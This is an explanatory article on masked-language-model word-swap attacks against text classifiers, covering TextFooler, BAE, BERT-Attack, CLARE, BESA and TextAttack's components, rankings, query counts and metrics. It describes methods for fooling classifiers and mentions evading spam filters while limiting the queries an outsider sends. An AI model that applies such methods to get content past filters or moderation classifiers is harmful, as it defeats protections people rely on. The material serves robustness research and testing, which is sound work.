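# Masked-language-model word-swap attacks on text classifiers, and how their outputs compare with hand-built test data

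## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and masked language models

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set. A spam filter labels messages as spam or legitimate, a sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels news stories as business, sport and so on. The program computes a score for each label and usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability.

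Developers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test texts it labels correctly. But an accurate classifier can still fail on texts very similar to ones it gets right. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing one word reversed a movie-review classifier's output. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative, though both phrases are praise.

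A word-swap attack searches for such replacements automatically. The word "attack" comes from computer security, and a spammer could use the method to evade a filter, but people usually attack a classifier (the target classifier) to test how far they can rely on it.

### Adversarial examples in images and in text

The "Spotless" sentence is an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the term for real inputs with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model answer wrongly with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the practice as an evasion attack, in which someone alters the input to a trained model but not its training data.

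For text there is one more condition: a human reader must still give the altered version the original label. Otherwise the exercise is trivial, since changing "perfect" to "dreadful" changes the prediction and ought to. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the task down as two requirements. For a classifier F, an original text X and an altered text X′:

F(X′) ≠ F(X)  and  Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

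Sim is a similarity score that a program computes, and ε is the minimum score, which the attacker picks. An attack tries hundreds of altered texts, too many for anyone to read, so it uses the score as an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

Researchers first studied adversarial examples in images, which are easier to attack than text. A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits, so a change smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range disappears in storage. An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then change every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why this works. If the input has n values and the model's weights have average size m, the changes together shift the output by ε × m × n. Because n can be many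 thousands, the shift can be large even when each change is negligible. In their best-known demonstration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a change that the eye cannot detect makes a model classify a panda as a gibbon.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, name two obstacles to constructing adversarial examples for text. The first is that words are discrete. An attacker cannot move "poor" slightly toward "terrible", because a gradient step inside the model has to end up at an actual word. The second is that the altered text must stay coherent with the original. Since every change to a text is visible, the attacker has to settle for changes that make no difference to the reader.

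The number of possible changes is also enormous. A 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes for each word has 51²⁰ versions, more than 10³⁴, and an attack tries perhaps a few hundred of them, so its success depends heavily on which ones it tries. A small teaching experiment in *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) incidentally illustrates this. A one-step gradient attack cut a digit-recognition model's accuracy from 98.63% to 1.72% at the largest setting. The experiment also tested a spam classifier with a short list of edits fixed in advance (digits for letters, extra spaces, a polite closing phrase), and the classifier labelled no spam message as legitimate. The two results are not directly comparable, because the image attack used the model's own gradient and the text edits used no information from the model. Text attacks that search for effective changes succeed much more often.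 *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 99% with a word-level search against three kinds of classifier, one of which had already been trained on adversarial examples.

### What the attacker can see

How an attack searches depends on what the attacker can learn about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's output. NIST calls this query access and notes that the output may be only a label or may include the model's confidence, as with a cloud-hosted classifier.

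Most word-swap attacks assume a black-box setting in which the attacker can see the classifier's output probabilities but not its architecture, parameters or training data. Garg and Ramakrishnan call this the soft-label setting. Each call to the classifier is one query.

The probabilities show the attacker which swaps help, even when the prediction doesn't change. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 97% to 90%, for example, the attacker can keep it and add a second one. If the classifier returned only the label, that swap would look the same as one with no effect. Assuming access to the probabilities is reasonable for developers who test their own model, since they already have them. The assumption is less safe for an outsider facing a filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", and success rates from the soft-label setting probably overstate what such an outsider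 could do with the same method.

### Synonym attacks and TextFooler

The first attacks on text misspelled, deleted or added words, and the results often looked wrong at a glance. The next attacks replaced words with synonyms. Some took their synonyms from WordNet, a database that linguists compiled by hand. Others used word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers (a vector) so that related words have similar vectors. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Plain embeddings tend to put opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" close together, so several attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart.

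TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, became the standard baseline. It works through a text as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the score of the correct label falls, and ranks the words by that fall. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word it looks up the nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, at most 50 of them and only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
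3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. It puts each remaining neighbour into the sentence and discards those for which the whole sentence drifts too far from the original. The measure is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a single vector.
5. It queries the target classifier with the survivors. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

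One of its outputs replaces "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in a line about characters estranged from reality. These swaps reversed the classifier's prediction.

The weak point is step 2. The embedding holds one vector per word, so a word has the same neighbours in every sentence, whatever it means there. The later filters take context into account, but they can only remove candidates. Jin and colleagues report the resulting errors themselves. In a sentence where one man "shows" the ransom money to another, for example, TextFooler wrote "testify". Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the same problem with "The restaurant service was poor", though they don't measure how often such errors occur. A synonym list for "poor" may offer "broke", which can describe a person without money but not a restaurant's service. A method that takes the rest of the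 sentence into account could offer "terrible".

Fixed lists remain in use, however. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process both images and text, takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors to keep the meaning consistent. It uses a masked language model only for words that the vectors do not cover.

### How BERT learns to fill in words

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. In 2020, three attacks, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, began to take their substitute words from such models.

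BERT reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words have their own token. BERT splits rarer words into pieces called sub-words. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. This complicates word swaps, because a single word may occupy two or three positions in the model's input.

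Pre-training, the first of two training stages, needs only unlabeled text. Devlin and colleagues used books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total. The procedure selects 15% of the token positions at random, and the model predicts the original token at each. In their example, the selected token is "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy". The procedure replaces the selected token with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time, as in "my dog is apple", and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to make "hairy" more probable.

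The mixture has a practical reason. The blank marker never occurs in the texts that people later classify, so a model that had only ever made predictions at blanks would face unfamiliar input. Random and unchanged words also keep the model from knowing which tokens it can trust, and it therefore has to form a context-based representation of all of them. (Random words make up only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do visible damage.)

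BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which set it apart from models that predict the next word from the preceding ones. In "The service was ___, so we left before dessert", the clue to the missing word comes after the gap. A left-to-right model has to predict the word from "The service was" alone, while BERT can use the whole sentence.

The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the pre-trained model into a classifier. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and its final layer produces a vector C at that position, which serves as a summary of the text. The developer adds one new layer with a weight matrix W that has a row for each label, and computes

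probabilities = softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax is the function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. Training on labelled examples then adjusts W and all of BERT's existing parameters together. In the smaller version of BERT the vector C has 768 numbers, so a positive/negative classifier needs only 1,536 new weights on top of 110 million old ones. Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor.

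Because fine-tuning takes little compute, many classifiers were built from the same pre-trained BERT. BERT can therefore be used to attack classifiers built from it. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used the original model to propose substitute words and fine-tuned versions of it as targets.

### The datasets

Five datasets turn up again and again in this literature. The sizes and average lengths are those that Jin and colleagues give.

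- Yelp: customer reviews, positive or negative. One or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive. 560,000 training texts, about 150 words each.
- IMDB: full-length movie reviews, positive or negative. 25,000 training texts, about 215 words each.
- MR: single sentences from movie reviews, positive or negative. 9,000 training texts, about 20 words each.
- AG News: the title and description of news articles in four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology). 120,000 training texts, about 43 words each.
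- MNLI, also written MultiNLI: pairs of sentences. The label says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. 433,000 training pairs from fiction, transcribed speech, government reports and other sources. Its second sentences average only 11 words, and an attack edits one sentence of the pair.

Researchers rarely test an attack on a whole test set. Jin et al. and Li et al. both used 1,000 randomly chosen test examples per dataset, so a difference of one percentage point in their results corresponds to ten texts.

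### How to measure an attack

Four numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Li and colleagues' attack on a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews can illustrate all four.

After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has tried to change each one. On Yelp, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 5.1%.

The attack success rate leaves out the texts that the classifier had wrong from the start, since there was nothing to attack. Out of 1,000 reviews the classifier labelled 956 correctly before the attack and 51 after it. The attack therefore flipped 905 of 956:

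(95.6 − 5.1) / 95.6 ≈ 94.7%

Subtracting the after-attack accuracy from 100 slightly overstates the success rate, and the gap grows as the original classifier gets worse. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on MR, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The success rate was therefore 86.6%, but the subtraction gives 88.5%. They loosely define success rate as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, but their reported figures fit the formula above. For a recurrent network on Yelp, they report a success rate of 97.8%, with accuracy falling from 96.0% to 2.1%.

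The perturbation rate is the share of words that an attack changes. Li and colleagues report 4.1% on Yelp, roughly six words in a review of average length. A lower rate can still mean more changed words when the texts are longer. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on MR and 6.1% on IMDB, or about three words in an MR sentence and thirteen in an IMDB review.

The query count is the average number of calls to the target classifier per text, 273 in the Yelp example. An attack with a higher count uses more resources and would be more conspicuous to whoever runs the classifier. Longer texts need more queries because there are more words to rank and try. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries per text on MR and 1,134 on IMDB.

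## How TextAttack assembles an attack and chooses which words to change

Before 2020, each attack on text came with its own code, and researchers tested it on their own choice of texts and target models. Results were hard to reproduce because papers left out small details that affected the outcome. Morris and colleagues wrote TextAttack, a free Python library, so that people could run different attacks under the same conditions. They rebuilt 16 published attacks from a shared set of components. These packaged attacks are called recipes, and TextAttack's current documentation lists 24.

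### The four components

Every recipe has four components:

- The goal function determines whether the model's output counts as a success for the attacker. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label counts. In a targeted attack, only one particular wrong label does.
- The transformation generates altered versions of a text, for example by replacing a word with a synonym.
- The constraints are tests that an altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
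- The search method determines which altered texts to try on the classifier and which changes to keep.

A user can replace one component and keep the others. Morris and colleagues give the example of TextFooler, whose search, transformation and constraints can attack a translation model if the user replaces its goal function with one that requires every word of the output to change.

For a single text, the components work together as follows:

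1. The goal function checks the classifier's prediction for the unaltered text. If the prediction is already wrong, TextAttack skips the text.
2. The search method selects one or more positions, and the transformation generates altered texts for them. Some constraints apply at this stage and rule out whole positions, such as function words and words that the attack has already changed.
3. The other constraints discard altered texts that drift too far from the original.
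4. The goal function queries the classifier with the remaining texts and scores each one. The score rises as the probability of the correct label falls.
5. If one of them gets a wrong label, the attack is successful. If none does, the search method keeps the most useful change and returns to step 2. The attack has failed when it runs out of positions or reaches a limit on queries.

In TextAttack's terms, BERT-Attack's result on 1,000 Yelp reviews would be 905 successful texts, 51 failed and 44 skipped. A "successful" text has passed the automated constraints, but no one has read it yet.

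TextAttack also stores the classifier's output and the results of the constraint checks for each text it has tried, so it doesn't need to query the classifier again if the search returns to the same text. This storage alone made the search five times faster for one attack that uses a genetic algorithm.

### Four recipes compared

The table compares the recipes for BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE with the one for A2T, a faster attack from 2021. A2T is meant for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their original labels.

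| | BAE | BERT-Attack | CLARE | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Same part of speech, though nouns and verbs may replace each other; sentence-encoder similarity in a 15-word window | At most 40% of words changed; sentence-encoder similarity over the whole text | Sentence-encoder similarity | Same part of speech; limit on the share of words changed; sentence-encoder similarity; word-embedding distance |
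| Transformation | Replace a word with a BERT prediction | Replace a word with a BERT prediction, including words assembled from sub-words | Replace a word, insert a word or merge two words, with a masked language model's predictions | Replace a word with a neighbour in the counter-fitted embedding, or with a BERT prediction in one variant |
| Search method | Greedy, after ranking words by deletion | Greedy, after ranking words by masking | Greedy, without a ranking | Greedy, after ranking words by gradient |

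All four recipes also leave function words alone and change no word twice.

A TextAttack recipe reconstructs a published attack and can differ from it. For several settings, comments in the code cite correspondence with the attacks' designers. According to that correspondence, BERT-Attack's 40% limit mainly saves queries on very hard texts and otherwise hardly matters, because most attacks need only a few changes. The comments also cite it for BERT-Attack's 48 candidates per word, which made the recipe so slow that TextAttack has since lowered the default to 8. Running the recipe with its default settings now tests a weaker attack than the one in the paper.

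The table also shows why it is hard to say which attack has the best search. BAE and BERT-Attack use nearly the same search method but different constraints, and CLARE also uses a different transformation. According to TextAttack's documentation, a higher success rate may come from a better search, a better transformation or simply looser constraints. To compare two search methods fairly, a researcher has to keep the other components fixed.

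### Greedy search, step by step

Half of the original 16 recipes, including BAE and BERT-Attack, use greedy search with word importance ranking. A greedy search takes the best option available at each step and never goes back to change it.

The attacks follow the same steps as TextFooler. They score each word's importance by deleting or masking it, then work through the words from most to least important. At each word, they try the candidates and keep the one that most lowers the correct label's score, stopping when the label changes. If no candidate lowers the score, they leave the word unchanged. If several candidates change the label, BERT-Attack takes the first, while BAE, like TextFooler, takes the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

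For a text S with correct label y, Li and colleagues define the importance of the word wᵢ as

I(wᵢ) = o_y(S) − o_y(S∖wᵢ)

where o_y is the classifier's score for the correct label, before the conversion to a probability, and S∖wᵢ is the text with BERT's mask marker in place of wᵢ. (TextAttack's recipe inserts the marker for an unknown word instead.) BAE deletes the word and compares probabilities:

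I(wᵢ) = P(y | S) − P(y | S without wᵢ)

Neither version is an exact guide. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and a mask marker doesn't appear in ordinary text. More importantly, both formulas measure the effect of removing a word, while the attack replaces it.

Take the sentence "The acting rescues a predictable story", with invented probabilities. The classifier gives it a 94% probability of being positive, which is the correct label. The search skips "the" and "a" and deletes the other words one at a time:

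| Deleted word | Probability of positive (invented) | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| rescues | 52% | 0.42 |
| acting | 85% | 0.09 |
| story | 91% | 0.03 |
| predictable | 97% | −0.03 |

The search starts with "rescues". Suppose the candidates "saves", "elevates" and "redeems" lower the probability of positive to 81%, 90% and 66%. None of them changes the label, so the search keeps "redeems", which lowers it the most. It then tries replacing "acting" with "performance", which gives 58%, and with "cast", which gives 47%. The classifier now labels "The cast redeems a predictable story" negative, though a reader would still call it positive. The attack took ten queries: one for the original sentence, four for the ranking and five for candidates.

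The last row shows a weakness in the ranking. "Predictable" counts against the positive label, so deleting it raises that label's probability, and the word ends up at the bottom of the list. But a substitute such as "formulaic" might count against the label even more strongly, in which case the best swap in the sentence would be at the position the search tries last.

One remedy is to test the real substitutes before sorting the words. TextAttack includes a ranking method that does this, taken from PWWS, a 2019 attack that uses WordNet synonyms. The method finds the largest effect of any substitute at each position and multiplies it by a weight based on the word's importance. This requires a query for every substitute of every word. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) ran both kinds of search on IMDB reviews in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*.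 Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, PWWS needed 1,498 queries per successful attack and changed 5% of the words. An ordinary greedy search, also with WordNet synonyms, needed 425 queries and changed 7%.

### How much the order matters

Li and colleagues tested the ranking by running BERT-Attack on MNLI three times, changing words in a different order each time. The classifier's accuracy was 85.1% before the attack.

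| Order | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Changing words in a good order lowers accuracy more and leaves more of the text intact. But even the worst order lowered the classifier's accuracy by 58 percentage points, compared with 77 for the best, so most of the damage comes from the substitutes and not from the choice of position. Li and colleagues report this test only for MNLI, which may understate the value of the ranking. The sentence that the attack alters averages only 11 words, so even a search that starts in the wrong place can soon reach a word that matters. The order probably matters more in a 200-word review.

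### CLARE's choice of action

BAE's and BERT-Attack's recipes can only replace a word. TextAttack's CLARE recipe has three actions at each position, and a masked language model supplies the new word for all of them:

- Replace exchanges one word for another, and the text keeps its length.
- Insert adds a word next to an existing one, so that "the ending" might become "the surprising ending".
- Merge puts one word in the place of two neighbours, so that "really good" might become "excellent".

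In each round, the recipe's search tries every permitted action at every permitted position and keeps the altered text that lowers the correct label's score the most. The next round starts from that text. The recipe has no separate ranking, and it avoids both weaknesses of a ranking made in advance because it measures the effect of real edits and does so again after every change.

CLARE also needs far more queries than the ordinary greedy search. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, Belde and colleagues counted 29,460 queries per successful attack, about 70 times as many, though CLARE changed only 1% of the words. On single-sentence movie reviews, it needed 1,605 queries and changed 7%. For IMDB reviews against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, they had to cap the attack at 25,000 queries because of their hardware, and the success rate was 51%. A developer with a local copy of the classifier may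 accept this many queries in exchange for small edits, but an outsider who sends tens of thousands of near-identical reviews to someone else's filter is likely to attract attention.

### When a fixed order misses a combination

Words in a sentence affect one another, so combining the individually best changes doesn't always give the best set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that swapping the most important word lowers the probability of the correct label from 94% to 66%. Swapping the second lowers it to 60%, so the greedy search keeps that swap too. Swapping the third then lowers it only to 55%. The first and third swaps without the second might have lowered it to 45% and changed the label, but the greedy search never tests that pair because it never undoes a swap.

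*BESA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported finding such cases in practice, where changing the top three words together left the prediction unchanged but changing only the first and third reversed it. The attack takes its candidates from BERT and replaces the fixed order with simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some changes that make the result worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones.

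BESA first finds the best candidate for every word and sorts the positions by the effect of that candidate. This already improves on ranking by deletion. It then tries to minimise

y = P(correct label) + 0.01 × (number of changed words)

The second term is a small charge for each altered word. At each step, BESA picks a position at random from a range near the top of the list, a range that widens as the search continues, and makes the swap there. If y falls, it keeps the swap. If y rises, it keeps the swap with probability

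p = e^(−(y_new − y)/T)

where T is the "temperature". A high temperature makes the search tolerant of bad changes, and T falls as the search proceeds. The search stops as soon as the classifier's label is wrong.

Yang and colleagues start T at 1,000 and stop when it falls below 50. Under their cooling rule, the search runs at only three temperatures, 1,000, 500 and about 167, with 20 steps at each. A single swap can raise y by at most 1.01, and even at the lowest temperature the probability of keeping such a swap is above 99%. With the printed settings, BESA therefore accepts practically every change, and the annealing rule has almost no effect. BESA still chooses positions at random, so after the first word it may go straight to the third and stop there, which a greedy search cannot do.

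The attack did well all the same. Yang and colleagues ran it and its competitors in TextAttack on 1,000 texts per dataset. These are the results against BERT classifiers:

| | Success rate, MR | Words changed, MR | Success rate, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 83.2% | 14.4% | 89.9% | 4.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| BESA | 97.9% | 11.0% | 99.8% | 2.7% |

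It is hard to tell how much of BESA's gain comes from the search, because its similarity requirement also differs from those of the other attacks. Yang and colleagues don't report a version of BESA with a fixed order, which would have separated the two effects.

The comparison measured running time, not the number of queries. BESA took 56,251 seconds (nearly 16 hours) on the 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with about two hours for BAE and five for BERT-Attack. Most of that time probably goes into preparation, because BESA queries the classifier with every accepted candidate for every word before the annealing begins. The annealing itself makes at most 60 swaps per text.

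### Making the ranking cheaper

Ranking words by deletion or masking takes one query per word before the attack changes any of them. For BERT-Attack, that is about 157 of the 273 queries for an average Yelp review, but only 43 of 213 for an AG News item. A ranking method that needs fewer queries could therefore save the most on long texts.

A2T avoids these queries by computing a gradient. TextAttack's implementation measures a word's importance by the size of the gradient at that word, averaged over its sub-words, and one computation covers the whole text. A2T is therefore a white-box method and needs access to the classifier's internals, which a developer training the classifier already has.

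Belde and colleagues tried to use fewer queries in the black-box setting. They started from BinarySelect, an earlier method that splits a text in half, removes each half in turn, and continues with the half whose removal lowers the correct label's score more, until one word is left. They generalised it to N parts and combined it with word-by-word ranking in two ways.

Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts, keeps the most influential one, and divides that again until the part is no longer than 10% of the original text. It then tests the remaining words one by one. For a 200-word review and N = 3, the selected parts have about 67, 22 and 7 words. Finding the first word takes 16 queries (three rounds of three, then seven single words), compared with 200 for a full ranking. One version starts with whole sentences to avoid cutting through them.

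Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. It sorts a separate set of validation texts into five length groups, finds which value of N takes the fewest queries for each group, and uses those values in the attack.

The saving in queries on the first word doesn't last, because the search has to go down through the parts again for each further word. When Belde and colleagues allowed only three changed words per IMDB review, plain three-way splitting needed 35 queries per successful attack and greedy search needed 215. Splitting succeeded less often, though (12% against 18%). Without the three-word limit, splitting needed 461 queries per successful attack and greedy search needed 425.

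Belde and colleagues' best method, sentence-level Hybrid Select, needed 362 queries against DistilBERT on IMDB. That is about 15% fewer than the 425 needed by greedy search, the usual method, but the share of changed words rose from 7% to 9%. Belde and colleagues report a larger saving, up to 25.82% on average, but their example compares Hybrid Select with BinarySelect, which needed 484 queries.

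They tested five target models on four datasets and a sixth, Llama 3, on only two of them, which gives 22 comparisons with greedy search:

- Word-level Hybrid Select with N = 3 needed fewer queries in 18 of the 22. All four exceptions are on Yelp. The largest and most regular savings, 17% to 25%, came on single-sentence movie reviews, where they amount to about ten queries. On IMDB, four of the six savings were 5% or less.
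- Dynamic Select on its own needed fewer queries in only one of the 22.

So Hybrid Select is a modest improvement, but Dynamic Select alone isn't. Both sets of figures exclude queries from failed attacks.

It is also uncertain whether the savings carry over to attacks with a masked language model, because the main experiments replaced words with WordNet synonyms. Belde and colleagues repeated part of the IMDB test with substitutes from BERT and found no significant difference. But with greedy search and a limit of 3, 5 or 15 changed words, the reported after-attack accuracy is identical for both sources of words. Two different sets of substitutes are unlikely to produce such exact matches, so the check needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

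### Attack and augmentation

TextAttack can also make word swaps without attacking a classifier. Its Augmenter takes a transformation and a set of constraints, the same ones a recipe uses, and produces altered copies of texts. It has no goal function, search method or target classifier. The user sets what fraction of each text to change and how many copies to make. Morris and colleagues intended the copies as additional training data, but a developer can also use them as test data.

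An attack and an augmentation run can therefore start from the same sentence and the same BERT candidates and still measure different things. The attack looks for a worst case, using the classifier's outputs to search for a version it gets wrong, and stops when it finds one. The Augmenter changes words without this feedback, so its copies are a sample of ordinary variants, and the classifier's accuracy on them estimates how often a routine change of wording causes an error.

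The two figures can be far apart for the same classifier. Suppose that 2% of the acceptable variants of a review get the wrong label. On randomly chosen variants the classifier is then 98% accurate. An attacker who tries 100 variants at random, and whose tries are independent, finds at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real variants of one text resemble each other, so the tries aren't independent, and a real attack doesn't choose at random. But the calculation shows how after-attack accuracy can fall to 5% without the classifier getting 95% of reworded texts wrong. An accuracy of 5% means that for 95% of the texts, the classifier either was wrong to begin with or fails on at least one variant within the attack's reach.

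## How a masked language model proposes replacement words

The search method determines which words to change, and the transformation supplies candidate replacements. TextFooler looks up its candidates in a fixed table, while BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE use a masked language model to generate them for each text. These three attacks differ in the text they give the model and in how they pick candidates from its predictions.

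### Masking the word or leaving it in place

BAE takes these steps for each word it tries to replace:

1. It puts BERT's mask marker in place of the word.
2. BERT computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at the masked position.
3. BAE takes the 50 most probable tokens and filters out unsuitable ones, such as function words.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and queries the target classifier.

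Because BERT uses the whole context, the candidates usually fit the grammar of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan compare two attacks on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises". BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and TextFooler changed it to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". A BERT classifier labeled both versions negative.

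A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad". BERT's input is "the food was ___" whether the reviewer wrote "good" or "bad", so its predictions are the same. Pre-training teaches BERT which words are probable in a context, and opposites are often probable in the same contexts. BAE therefore relies entirely on the filters it applies afterwards to preserve the original word's meaning.

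BERT-Attack gives BERT the complete text, with the word to be replaced left unmasked, and takes candidates from the predictions at that word's position. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". BERT can hardly recover "cat" if it is hidden, because "I like the dog" is just as fluent. When the word is visible, the predictions depend on it as well as its context, so the candidates should be closer to it in meaning.

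BERT can make predictions for visible words because its pre-training didn't mask every position where it had to predict a word. The word shown at an unmasked position was a clue to the correct word, but sometimes differed from it. When a visible word suits the context, BERT's top prediction is usually that word. BERT-Attack uses the lower-ranked tokens as candidate replacements.

The argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test a version of BERT-Attack that masks the word. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CLARE, offers a partial comparison. (Its lead author is a different Li.) It limits CLARE to replacements, for which CLARE masks the word, and compares it with BERT-Attack on AG News. The average sentence-encoder similarity to the original was 0.72 for CLARE and 0.71 for BERT-Attack. The attacks also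 differ in their language model and search, so these figures don't isolate the effect of masking, but they give no sign that leaving the word visible preserves much more meaning.

BERT can propose antonyms even when the original word is left visible. Li and colleagues write that BERT "does not distinguish synonyms and antonyms", and for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a separate dictionary.

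BERT-Attack also leaves the word in place to save computation. One run of BERT on the unmasked text gives predictions for every position, whereas masking requires a new run for each word. The saving is modest for a greedy search. On Yelp, BERT-Attack changes about six words per review, so masking would take at least six runs instead of one. The attack also makes 273 queries to the target classifier, which was itself a BERT model in that test.

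The drawback of a single run is that all its predictions come from the original text, so the candidates for the third word don't reflect the first two swaps. BAE masks the current version of the text, so its candidates do reflect earlier swaps. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack runs BERT again at each step of the search, so its candidates also reflect earlier swaps, but this takes more computation than a single run.

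### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BAE replaces a whole word with a single mask, however many tokens the word has, and BERT fills the mask with one token. So BAE can only propose words that have their own token in BERT's vocabulary.

BERT-Attack has a harder task, because it reads predictions at every position that the word occupies. "Flightless" occupies two, "flight" and "less", and BERT makes a separate list of predictions for each. To get whole words, BERT-Attack takes the top K predictions for each piece and forms every combination of them. A word with t pieces has

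K^t

combinations. BERT-Attack ranks them by perplexity and keeps the best K. Perplexity measures how improbable a sequence is according to a language model, so lower is better. TextAttack computes it from the predictions that BERT has already made:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(−1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability of the chosen piece at position i.

A small example with K = 3 and invented probabilities shows the calculation. Suppose BERT's predictions for the first piece of "flightless" are "flight" (0.90), "wing" (0.05) and "tail" (0.02), and those for the second are "less" (0.85), "s" (0.08) and "y" (0.001). The nine combinations have these perplexities:

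| | less | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **flight** | 1.1 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| **wing** | 4.9 | 15.8 | 141.4 |
| **tail** | 7.7 | 25.0 | 223.6 |

The best three are "flightless", "flights" and "wingless". The attack discards "flightless", since it is the original word, and tries the other two.

The formula multiplies the separate probabilities of the pieces, so two pieces that are each probable can form a word that doesn't exist, such as "wingy" in the table. The method also replaces a word only with one that has the same number of pieces.

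The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of pieces. With K = 48, a word in two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word in three has 110,592, compared with 64 and 512 when K = 8. The counts at K = 48 help explain TextAttack's warning about slowness.

Scoring the combinations need not be so slow, however. Li and colleagues measured their program on IMDB at 14.2 seconds per review without the sub-word method and 16.0 seconds with it, an increase of 13%. TextFooler took 42.4 seconds. TextAttack's code scores the combinations one at a time, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

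Most of that scoring is also unnecessary. Ties aside, a combination can be among the best 48 only if the ranks of its predictions multiply to 48 or less. There are 198 such combinations for two pieces and 540 for three. For example, a combination of the 10th prediction for one piece and the 6th for the other can't be among the best 48, because 60 combinations, including this one, use predictions ranked at least as high for both pieces and are therefore at least as probable.

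Li and colleagues tested what the sub-word method contributes by running the attack without it, so the attack skipped every word split into more than one piece. For MNLI, the attack edited the first sentence of each pair.

| | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Sentence-encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, with sub-words | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| Yelp, without | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.74 |
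| MNLI, with sub-words | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.68 |
| MNLI, without | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0.63 |

The method improves all three measures on both datasets, but only slightly. On Yelp, the difference in accuracy is 20 reviews out of 1,000. Apparently, most words that matter to these classifiers either are common enough to have their own token or have a neighbour that does.

### Inserting and merging words

A masked language model can fill a blank anywhere, including between two words. Garg and Ramakrishnan use this to insert words as well as replace them. BAE has four modes, which the paper illustrates with the sentence about delights and surprises:

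| Mode | Action at each word | Output |
|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | Replace the word | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
| BAE-I | Insert a word to its left or right | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| BAE-R/I | Either replace the word or insert one beside it | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises |
| BAE-R+I | Replace the word, then insert one beside it | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises |

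The BERT classifier labeled all four outputs negative. Two of them contain poor English ("film platform", "several pleasure"), even though the masked language model uses context to propose words.

Software often leaves out BAE's insertion modes. TextAttack's BAE recipe covers only BAE-R. OpenAttack, another Python library of text attacks, supports all four modes, but its default replacement rate is 1 and its default insertion rate is 0, which apparently amounts to BAE-R.

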